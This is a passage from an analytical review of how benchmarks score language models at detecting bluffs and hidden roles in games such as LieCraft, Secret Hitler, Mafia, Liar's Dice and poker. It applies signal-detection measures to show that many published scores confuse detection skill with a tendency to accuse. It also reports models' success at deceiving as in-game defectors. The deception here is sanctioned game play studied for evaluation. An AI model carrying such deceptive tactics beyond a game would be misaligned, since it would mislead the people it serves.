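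A tester can learn more by comparing challenges with the card odds. Dong and colleagues do something similar for tool use. They give each question an evidence score and plot how often the model says yes at each score. The slope of the curve replaces d′, and the point where the model is equally likely to say yes or no replaces c. Card odds could serve as the evidence score in Coup, although the slope would then measure only how well a model uses the cards. The tester should first check that the log accounts for every card. The log of the Duke game lists two cards in the deck, but with eight cards in players' hands and four face up, there should be three.

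### Points for accusing and abstaining

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models play over 1,000 games in ten settings, including a hospital and an insurance company. Each game has three missions. At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors. Only the defectors learn who the defectors are. The players then secretly play cards that help or harm the mission, see the shuffled results and discuss them. Five cooperators playing perfectly still have about a 9 per cent chance of playing three harmful cards through bad luck, so harmful cards don't prove that anyone defected. Finally, each player nominates a suspect or nobody, but only the cooperators' nominations count.

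The accusation score depends on n, the number of other players, and d, the number of defectors among them:

correct accusation = n/d

false accusation = −(1 + d/n)

no accusation = 1 − 2d/n

With one defector among four other players, a correct accusation scores 4, a false one −1.25 and abstaining 0.5. If p is the chance that the suspect is the defector, accusing is better when

4p − 1.25(1 − p) > 0.5

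which means that p must be above one third. The table gives the same calculation for two and three defectors.

| Defectors among the other four | Correct accusation | False accusation | No accusation | Accuse if the chance is above | Average for accusing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 43% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.33 | −1.75 | −0.5 | 41% | 0.56 |

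A model that always abstains does much better than one that accuses at random when there is one defector, but worse when there are two or three. Olson and colleagues wanted the score to measure performance relative to random guessing, but a random guesser averages (d/n)², so a model that guesses gets a higher score if it happens to play with more defectors.

The published penalty is also inconsistent. Olson and colleagues give its range as −1.75 to −0.25, but their formula produces −1.25 or harsher whenever there is a defector to find. If the penalty for a false accusation were only −0.25 with one defector, accusing would be worthwhile above an 18 per cent chance of being right, and a random accusation would average 0.81, more than abstaining. Anyone using the score should check which penalty the released code applies.

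The models' average scores ran from about 1.1 to 1.7. A player that always abstained or accused at random would average at most 1 under either version of the penalty, so even the weakest model apparently made some use of the evidence. But the averages don't show how much of the difference between models came from their thresholds. Suppose a cooperator plays 100 missions with one defector each, and its main suspect has a 60 per cent chance of being the defector in 40 missions and a 30 per cent chance in the other 60. It averages 1.06 if it accuses only in those 40, 0.96 if it accuses every time, and 0.5 if it never accuses.

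Maximising points in the game requires a different threshold. On the example mission card, cooperators gain 5 points if they accuse a defector, lose 5 if they accuse a cooperator and get nothing if they accuse nobody. Ignoring the bonus that a defector misses when correctly accused, a player whose nomination decides the outcome should therefore accuse only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If accusing nobody earned 2 points, as it does in some games, the threshold would be 70 per cent. A cooperator who is 40 per cent sure should expect more points from abstaining but a higher accusation score from accusing, so some of the models with low accusation scores may have been playing the game well.

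### Points for challenging and passing

Zeng and Rudzicz make the detection score part of Liar's Bar. Players know the points in advance, so the game's goal does not conflict with a separate measure.

| | The play was a bluff | The play was honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenge** | +2 | −1 if the caller survives the trigger pull |
| **Pass** | 0 | +2 |

The rules list no points for letting a bluff pass, so that cell is zero. Ignoring the revolvers, the right choice earns the caller 3 points more than the wrong one if the play is honest, and 2 points more if it is a bluff. The caller should therefore challenge only if the chance of a bluff is above 60 per cent.

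A player who dies loses 2 points instead of 1, and anyone who survives a round in which another player dies gains 1. Including these points moves the threshold only to between 51 and 65 per cent, even when the next pull is certain to kill one of the two players. The rest of the danger is that a dead player can't earn points in later rounds.

The table below applies the four basic payoffs to callers A and B, who have the same d′ of 1.28, and to a caller who never challenges.

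| Share of plays that are bluffs | A's points per 100 plays | B's points per 100 plays | Never challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 149 | 89 | 140 |
| 50% | 135 | 115 | 100 |
| 70% | 121 | 141 | 60 |

A wins comfortably when most plays are honest, and B wins when most are bluffs. Opponents also affect the totals directly, because each honest play gives a caller 2 points for not challenging. A caller who never challenges earns more against honest opponents than A or B earns against frequent bluffers, except for B's score of 141.

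A player's total for a whole game measures detection even less well, because it includes 3 points for being the last survivor, 2 for coming second and 2 for getting rid of every card without a challenge. To score detection, the tester has to separate out the challenge decisions and should still report their hit and false-alarm rates.

### Do better accusers make better defectors?

Olson and colleagues also plotted each model's accusation score against its sabotage rate, which is how often the model succeeded as a defector. They describe a rising trend but give no correlation coefficient, and they conclude that models get better at deceiving as they get better at detecting deception. Some experiments with people have found a similar link, though most haven't.

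The models chose their own roles, so the amount of evidence differs between them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector, but it defected in only about 5 per cent of missions. Each model played at least 30 games in each of the ten settings, so Claude's sabotage rate may come from as few as 50 missions. The margin of error would then be about 14 percentage points either way, which is large given that sabotage rates across the 12 models ranged from roughly 20 to 45 per cent. More than 90 per cent of Claude's defections also came from just two settings, a fantasy quest and a criminal gang, where sabotage may be easier.

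Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best accuser, but only cooperators can earn an accusation score, and Gemini cooperated in only 20 per cent of missions. Gemini was also the most frequent defector, and no model played against itself, so only the other models faced it. The published rates imply an average of about 0.9 defectors among the other players in Gemini's missions, compared with 1.2 in Claude's. A correct accusation scores 4 when there is one defector and 2 when there are two, so Gemini's correct accusations probably scored more on average.

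With 12 models, the lack of self-play would also produce a correlation of about 0.18 between detecting lies and telling them well, even if the two skills were unrelated. That is too small to explain a strong trend, but the strength of this trend is hard to judge without a coefficient. A mixed model with terms for both accuser and defector, fitted to the individual nominations, would be a better test.

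### Naming the guilty player

In other tests, a model has to identify the liars. Secret Hitler is a game for five or more players in which a liberal majority doesn't know who belongs to the fascist team. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) used the five-player version, with three liberals, one fascist and Hitler. After each round, a model playing as a liberal had to name the other four players' roles. It could answer "Unknown", but that counted as wrong. Role-identification accuracy is the fraction of questions answered correctly.

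| Model | All players | Liberals | Fascist | Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.4% | 17.3% | 21.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9% | 30.1% | 53.0% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 41.4% | 40.1% | 54.6% | 31.1% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 44.3% | 40.1% | 61.2% | 36.1% |
| Always answering "liberal" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bauer compares the models with a player who guesses at random but in the right proportions and would score 37.5 per cent. Only Qwen and R1 Distill score higher. None of the five models beats the player in the last row, who calls everyone a liberal and is right half the time because two of the other four players are liberals.

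The models may still have had some ability to tell roles apart. R1 Distill identified Hitler 36 per cent of the time, which is far more useful to a liberal than always answering "liberal". Its accuracy averaged across the three roles was 46 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for always answering "liberal". But if R1 Distill had always named the most likely role given its evidence, it should have scored at least 50 per cent overall. Its estimates of the odds must have been wrong, or it called players fascists too readily, or it lost marks for answering "Unknown".

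R1 Distill recognised 61 per cent of fascists but failed to recognise 60 per cent of liberals. The published figures don't show whether it called those liberals fascists or answered "Unknown". If it called them all fascists, its d′ for telling the two roles apart was about zero. If it answered "Unknown" for all of them, it made no false accusations and could have been very good at telling the roles apart.

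Bauer also measures how well fascists hide their role. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads the game and guesses the role, and an answer of "Unknown" counts as a success for the deceiver. If the guesser became more cautious and answered "Unknown" more often, every fascist would appear to be a better liar.

In a separate experiment, Bauer shifted the balance between the two kinds of error by giving Llama 3.3 70B advice on how to play its role. When playing as a liberal, the model then recognised 61.2 per cent of other liberals, up from 56.4 per cent, but only 43.3 per cent of fascists, down from 57.5 per cent. The advice seems to have made it less likely to call anyone a fascist. Overall accuracy barely reflected this change, falling from 43.1 to 41.3 per cent.

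### Choices that leave no room for a threshold

Mini-Mafia avoids the problem by making the villager vote for either the mafioso or the detective. Costa and Vicente found that Grok 3 Mini made the right choice 85.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6 per cent, no better than chance. For a choice between two options, these figures correspond to d′ values of about 1.5 and 0.02, if the villager has no bias toward either option.

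The models did have small preferences of this kind. Players named Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players named Diana, and detectives won 7.1 points more often than usual when they spoke last. Names and speaking order were assigned at random, so neither team benefited overall, but a villager swayed by a player's name or speaking position will make more mistakes.

Even when the game forces a choice, the other players affect how often the villager wins. As the villager, Claude Opus 4.1 won 93 out of 100 games when GPT-5 Mini played both other roles, but only 43 when Mistral 7B did. The villager can also win after a wrong vote. In one game, the villager voted for the detective, but the mafioso voted for the villager instead of the detective. This led to a three-way tie, and the random tie-break arrested the mafioso. A tester should therefore score the villager's vote rather than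 the result of the game.

When a guesser must choose among more than two players, the score expected from chance depends on the number of suspects. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), an automatic detector tried to identify the mafia from game transcripts. On the looser of two measures, it was right for 58.6 per cent of games between people and 52.3 per cent of games between language models. The difference suggests that the models were better at hiding, but part of it comes from the different numbers of players. Random guessing would have scored 40.3 per cent on the human games and 37.8 per cent on the model games. Subtracting these baselines reduces the gap from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8.

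*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) uses a fixed baseline of 25 per cent for the Chameleon game, in which players who share a secret word try to find the one who doesn't know it. All the models tested beat the baseline, and GPT-5 did best. The evidence comes from the words players offer as clues, so a high score may mean that the chameleon gave itself away.

In the Werewolf test from *Beyond Survival* (2025), a vote counts as correct only if it matches the vote of the winning side's most valuable player, so a model can vote for a real werewolf and get no credit because that player chose somebody else. The test also compares the model's list of suspected opponents with the true roles, which measures detection more directly. A longer list will include more real opponents but also more innocent players, so the tester needs to report both counts.

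### The same skill at two thresholds

The table below shows how each score changes when a player becomes more willing to accuse but no better at spotting lies. For the scores based on claims, the reluctant player is caller A, the eager one is caller B, and 30 per cent of claims are lies. For the accusation score and identification accuracy, both are the cooperator, who accuses in 40 of 100 missions when reluctant and in all 100 when eager. The forced choice is between one lie and one truth, with a d′ of 1.28.

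| Score | Reluctant player | Eager player | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge win rate, as in Coup | 68% | 44% | Challenging only when almost certain |
| Share of bluffs that go unchallenged, as in Coup | 50% | 10% | Challenging everything, if lower is better |
| Share of honest claims doubted, as in Four Bridges | 10% | 50% | Never doubting anyone, if lower is better |
| Liar's Bar points per 100 plays | 149 | 89 | Challenging above a 60% chance of a bluff |
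| LieCraft accusation score | 1.06 | 0.96 | Accusing above a 33% chance, with one defector |
| Identification accuracy with "Unknown" marked wrong, as in Secret Hitler | 24% | 42% | Always giving the likeliest answer |
| Accuracy in a forced choice, as in Mini-Mafia | 82% | 82% | Choosing the more suspicious player |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 | No particular threshold |

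## Games where the caller is scored by winnings

Several tests of language models report only chips or matches won. The total depends on a model's bets, bluffs and calls, and on the cards it gets, so a model with a high total may be good at judging bluffs or just at betting.

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models of February 2026 play 900,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em. GPT-5.2 won the most, 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). OpenAI's o3 won 29.7, and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. Yet o3 and GPT-5 mini folded to an opening raise almost equally often, 22 and 21 per cent of the time, so something else must explain the gap of about 125 big blinds per 100 hands between them.

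The total also depends on who else is playing. Grok 4 came third with 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It made much of its profit from a few lopsided pairings, including one with GPT-5 mini.

Newer ratings from the same platform reflect individual calls even less directly. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 28 models on poker matches played up to 8 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra led with 439 points, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417, GPT-5.5 with 412 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 379. On this scale, Astra's 22-point lead means it should beat Sol in about 53 per cent of matches. Each match of 100 hands counts only as a win, draw or loss, so one very large pot can outweigh good folds in the other 99 hands.

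In June 2026, Singla and colleagues replaced the single ranking with nine measures. Four of their seven models came first on at least one measure. Lasting memory helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. A tester should therefore treat the same model with and without memory as two callers.

### Showdown statistics

Two common poker statistics come closer to describing a caller. One is how often a player who stays in past the first betting round reaches a showdown, where the remaining players compare cards. The other is how often the player wins there. If every showdown followed a call of a final bet, the first would resemble a challenge rate and the second challenge precision.

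Even then, the share of showdowns a caller wins only loosely resembles precision. In the invented example of 100 last-round bets used earlier to compare definitions of a bluff, the caller called 39 and won 32 of those showdowns, or 82 per cent. But only 18 of the 39 calls were against weak hands, so the precision was 46 per cent. In 15 of the winning calls, the claimant had a decent hand and the caller had a better one.

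Most showdowns may not involve such a call. Suppose the same player also reaches 61 showdowns because both players checked, and 20 because an opponent called the player's own bet. If the player wins 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, the published figure will be 72 wins from 120 showdowns, or 60 per cent. In 81 of those showdowns, about two thirds, the player did not decide whether to believe a bet.

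Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) reports the share of showdowns won by each of 17 models, which played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. In the December 2025 results, GPT-5.2 had the highest rating and the best showdown record. According to Vals AI, a high share usually means stronger hands, and a low one means riskier calls or bluffs. A player who folds to every bluff and shows down only excellent cards will therefore score very well on this measure.

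The two kinds of figure are more useful together. Llama 4 Maverick often folded after putting chips in, yet it won very few of its showdowns. A player that was only reluctant to call should win more of its showdowns, because it waits for better hands, so this suggests that Maverick chose the wrong hands to continue with. However, the percentage of showdowns won is hard to interpret at a ten-seat table, because a showdown between four players has three losers.

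Chip winnings are also very noisy over short matches. In one comparison, Vals AI gave different models the same pair of aces, the best starting hand, and the models' results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467.

### Taking luck out of the total

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), Provost, Ilenic and colleagues tested models against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. For the March 2026 results, each model played 5,000 two-player hands. The researchers used AIVAT ("action-informed value assessment tool"), which Burch, Schmid and colleagues introduced in *AIVAT* (2016), to reduce the effect of luck.

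AIVAT first replaces the actual result with an average of the results for every hand the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play each hand the way it did. The researchers can calculate these probabilities because they know the program's strategy. AIVAT can include the other hands because the model can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way against any of them.

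AIVAT then corrects for the cards that came up. Suppose a rough estimate puts the model 4 big blinds ahead after the last card, but only 1 ahead on average over all the cards that could have come. Luck gained the model 3 big blinds, so AIVAT subtracts 3. It makes the same kind of correction when the program chooses at random between, say, betting and checking.

These corrections average zero over all possible cards and choices, so a poor estimate leaves more noise in the score but doesn't favour either player. Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation to about a third, which gives the same precision from roughly a tenth of the hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar reduction of 68 per cent over a million hands in which a poker program played itself.

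GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips. Averaging over the program's possible hands lowers that to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for luck in the cards and 13.8 for luck in the program's choices leaves a loss of 17.8. The table gives March 2026 results in the same units.

| Player | Actual chips | After AIVAT | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
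| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| Program that always checks or calls | −269.3 | −241.0 | 13.4 |

The standard errors come from the appendix because the margins in the main results table are one standard error for some players and about two for others. The top three models are too close to rank.

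Even with luck removed, total winnings don't measure how well a player detects bluffs, as the two simple programs at the bottom show. One never calls and the other always calls, so neither distinguishes bluffs from strong bets, and both have a d′ of zero. Yet their losses differ by 176 big blinds per 100 hands. Grok 4 did about as well as the program that always folds, but its total doesn't show whether it called badly or bet badly.

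GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its own hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. A fold caused by such a misreading doesn't show that the model misjudged a bluff.

Provost and colleagues also point out that their program doesn't adapt, so the benchmark penalizes only actions that lose chips against equilibrium play, not reasonable actions taken at the wrong frequencies. A caller can therefore fold too often without being penalized, as in the one-bet game.

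Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026), a page that collects scores from other sources, has later results. In May 2026 it listed losses of 132 for GPT-5.5 and 170 for Claude Opus 4.7. The page gives the unit as "BB/h", but its figures for older models match those of Provost and colleagues only if the unit is thousandths of a big blind per hand. GPT-5.5 therefore lost about 13 big blinds per 100 hands, and Opus 4.7 lost about 17. A rule-based program with no language model lost the same amount as GPT-5.5.

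### Agreement with a solver

*POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) scores models on their decisions instead of the chips they win. Models choose the next action in 11,000 situations from six-player hold'em. The correct answer is the action chosen more than half the time by a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play. In January 2025, GPT-4 chose the correct action in 53.55 per cent of situations.

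Each situation specifies the player's cards, the community cards and the betting so far, but gives the opponent no actual hand, so there is no bluff to catch. The solver bases its call on all the hands the opponent might hold, and the call would still be correct if the opponent turned out to have a very strong one. The scoring can also be harsh on close decisions. If the solver folds 55 per cent of the time and calls 45 per cent, a model that calls gets no credit, although an equilibrium player mixes two actions only when their expected winnings are equal.

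A model's agreement with the solver also reflects both its judgement and its tendency to call. In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju gave the full test to seven models in 2026. GPT-5 mini agreed with the solver 59.9 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed 59.3 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B came last at 27.0 per cent. It did best of the seven when the right answer was to call, because it called indiscriminately, and worst at every other action.

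Sattiraju also sorted the situations by skill, and one category is bluff-catching. But within each category after the first betting round, the same action is always correct. For bluff-catching, that action is presumably a call, so a model that always called would get a perfect score there.

A better use of the same data would be to compare a model's call rate when the solver calls with its call rate when the solver folds. These two rates give a d′ for agreement with the solver, separate from the model's general willingness to call. That d′ would measure knowledge of poker strategy, not detection of a particular opponent's bluffs.

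### Who made the last bid?

The calculation that gave GPT-4.1 a challenge precision of 35 per cent in Liar's Poker also works for the other opponents of Solly, the program Dewey and colleagues trained. They reported in November 2025 that Solly beat o3 in 55 per cent of 1,000 two-player hands.

| Solly's opponent | Hands | Hands won | Hands ending in its challenge | Its challenges that were right | Its final bids that were right |
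|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 40% | 76% | 35% | 57% |
| o3 | 1,000 | 45% | 60% | 35% | 59% |
| Elite human players | 100 | 52% | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| Program trained to exploit Solly | 1,000 | 55% | 42% | 62% | 50% |

o3 won more hands than GPT-4.1, but its challenges were no more accurate. It mostly gained by challenging less and letting more hands end on its own bid, which was the better side to be on. The program trained to exploit Solly did it the other way round, with accurate challenges and less reliable bids. The human figure for challenges comes from only about 40 hands, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent.

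Both language models calculated from the odds of the unseen digits, bid the same way whenever they had the same information, and generally treated Solly's bids as honest. They still challenged often, which seems odd given that assumption. Dewey and colleagues suggest that the models may have bid only when they estimated that a bid was more likely true than false. If so, they made many of their challenges because no higher bid met that condition, not because they judged that Solly was bluffing.

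Dewey and colleagues have since added newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They all did worse than Solly when playing without help. Each new test lasted only 200 hands, so each win rate has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues (September 2026) ran a Liar's Dice experiment that is better designed for studying callers, but they too report only wins and payoffs. Their agent, SAGE, won 74.7 per cent of 360 games against six types of opponent, while the same language model without SAGE won 60.8 per cent. Two of the opponents, the Bluffer and the Honest player, differ in how often their bids are false, so a good caller should challenge the Bluffer more often. Two others, the Aggressive and the Conservative Challenger, differ mainly in how readily they challenge, so they test the agent's own bluffing. The average over all six opponents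 combines calling and bluffing ability.

A successful challenge can depend on the challenger's previous bid. In one printed game, SAGE judged that its opponent was conservative and would raise by the smallest possible step. It therefore bid two threes instead of three threes, which left room for a raise to three ones. The opponent made that raise, and SAGE challenged and won. SAGE deserves credit for setting up the false bid as well as for challenging it.

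In another test, the opponent switched from bluffing to conservative play halfway through. SAGE finished 34 points ahead over 80 games, but a fixed near-equilibrium strategy finished 42 ahead without modelling the opponent. Points alone can't show whether SAGE detected the change. Its challenge rates before and after the switch would be better evidence.

### Countering hidden offers

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) used a game in which players collect sets of animal cards. A player can offer face-down money cards for an opponent's animal. Some money cards are worth nothing, so the whole offer may be a bluff. The opponent either accepts without looking or makes a counter-offer. If the opponent counters, the players swap the money, and whoever offered more wins the animal. Accepting is therefore like letting a claim pass, and countering is like challenging it.

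The table gives results published in May 2026 from 98 games. The ratings measure overall success in the game. The three players whose names end in "Agent" are simple programs.

| Player | Rating | Offers accepted | Own offers worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 36.3% | 8.8% |
| TrackerAgent | 28.7 | 0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 32.1% | 7.0% |
| SetRaceAgent | 27.3 | 34.8% | 23.0% |
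| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 44.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 45.1% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 28.6% | 15.2% |
| EconomyAgent | 22.1 | 14.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 26.4% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 51.1% | 25.7% |

TrackerAgent came second without accepting any offers. It countered bluffs and real offers alike, so its d′ is zero by the usual convention. This strategy can work because a false alarm in this game can lose very few coins. If winning the animal instead of losing it is worth 200 coins, a counter of 10 coins against a worthless offer wins and leaves the player 190 better off than accepting. Against a large offer, the same counter loses, but the player still receives the money and is only 10 coins worse off than accepting. Countering is therefore better on average whenever the chance of a bluff is above 5 per cent.

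Every player in the table bluffed more often than that. On these assumptions, the models that accepted a third or half of their offers were probably too trusting, unless they had no small cards to counter with. But the accept rates don't show how well the models recognised bluffs. If 18 per cent of the offers to Gemini 3 Flash were worthless, it could have countered all of them or none of them with the same accept rate. Müller and Müller's logs record every offer and reply, so anyone with access to them could tell these cases apart. Offers from players who have visibly run out of money should be counted separately, like other provable lies.

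### Extracting d′ and c from a poker log

Game Arena is the best source for a similar calculation in poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released full records of their hands. The later poker dataset covers almost 30,000 matches of 100 hands each, or about three million hands. Playing a match costs roughly $35, so re-scoring the existing records is much cheaper than playing the matches again.

1. Keep the decisions after the last community card in which the caller faces a bet and either calls or folds. Earlier bets may be semi-bluffs. A raise is a new bet with its own chance of being a bluff, so count raises separately.
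2. Look up the claimant's cards for every decision, including the folds, which never reach a showdown.
3. Fix the definition of a bluff before looking at the calls. For example, a bet could count as a bluff if the hand beats fewer than 30 per cent of the hands possible with those community cards. This rule ignores the caller's own hand.
4. Set aside decisions that the caller's cards settle, such as a call with an unbeatable hand. Ideally, keep only hands that beat the bluffs and lose to the other bets, which poker players call bluff-catchers.
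5. Group the decisions by opponent and by the size of the bet relative to the pot, then compute d′ and c for each group.

The results below are invented and cover one caller against one opponent. The best criterion c depends on the pot odds and the share of bluffs at each bet size.

| Size of the bet | Bluffs called | Other bets called | d′ | c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 74 of 100 | 132 of 300 | 0.79 | −0.25 | 0 |
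| The pot | 74 of 120 | 86 of 280 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Twice the pot | 37 of 80 | 22 of 120 | 0.81 | +0.50 | 0 |
| All sizes together | 185 of 300 | 240 of 700 | 0.70 | +0.05 | – |

This caller is too eager to call small bets and too reluctant to call big ones, although the combined figures suggest a slightly weaker caller with almost no bias. Calling less as bets grow would be right if the share of bluffs stayed the same, but here that share rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The caller has noticed the higher price of a call but not the extra bluffs. The mistake costs about 8 pots over the 200 biggest bets and about 1 pot over the 400 smallest.

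In Game Arena, the models see both players' cards after every hand, even if someone folded. This reveals the bluffs a caller folded to, something that rarely happens in ordinary poker, and lets both players adapt during a match, so the analyst should compare the first and last 50 hands before combining them. The organizers also play each sequence of deals twice, with the players swapping seats and cards. The analyst should keep the two matches together when resampling for confidence intervals, because their results depend on the same deals.

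GTO Wizard's records would allow a stricter test, though 5,000 hands may contain few suitable decisions. Provost and colleagues already use the program's strategy to calculate how likely it was to hold each hand. An analyst could use the same probabilities to calculate the chance that any final bet was a bluff, given the caller's cards and the betting. This is the ideal observer's estimate, and the analyst could compare a model's calls with it directly.
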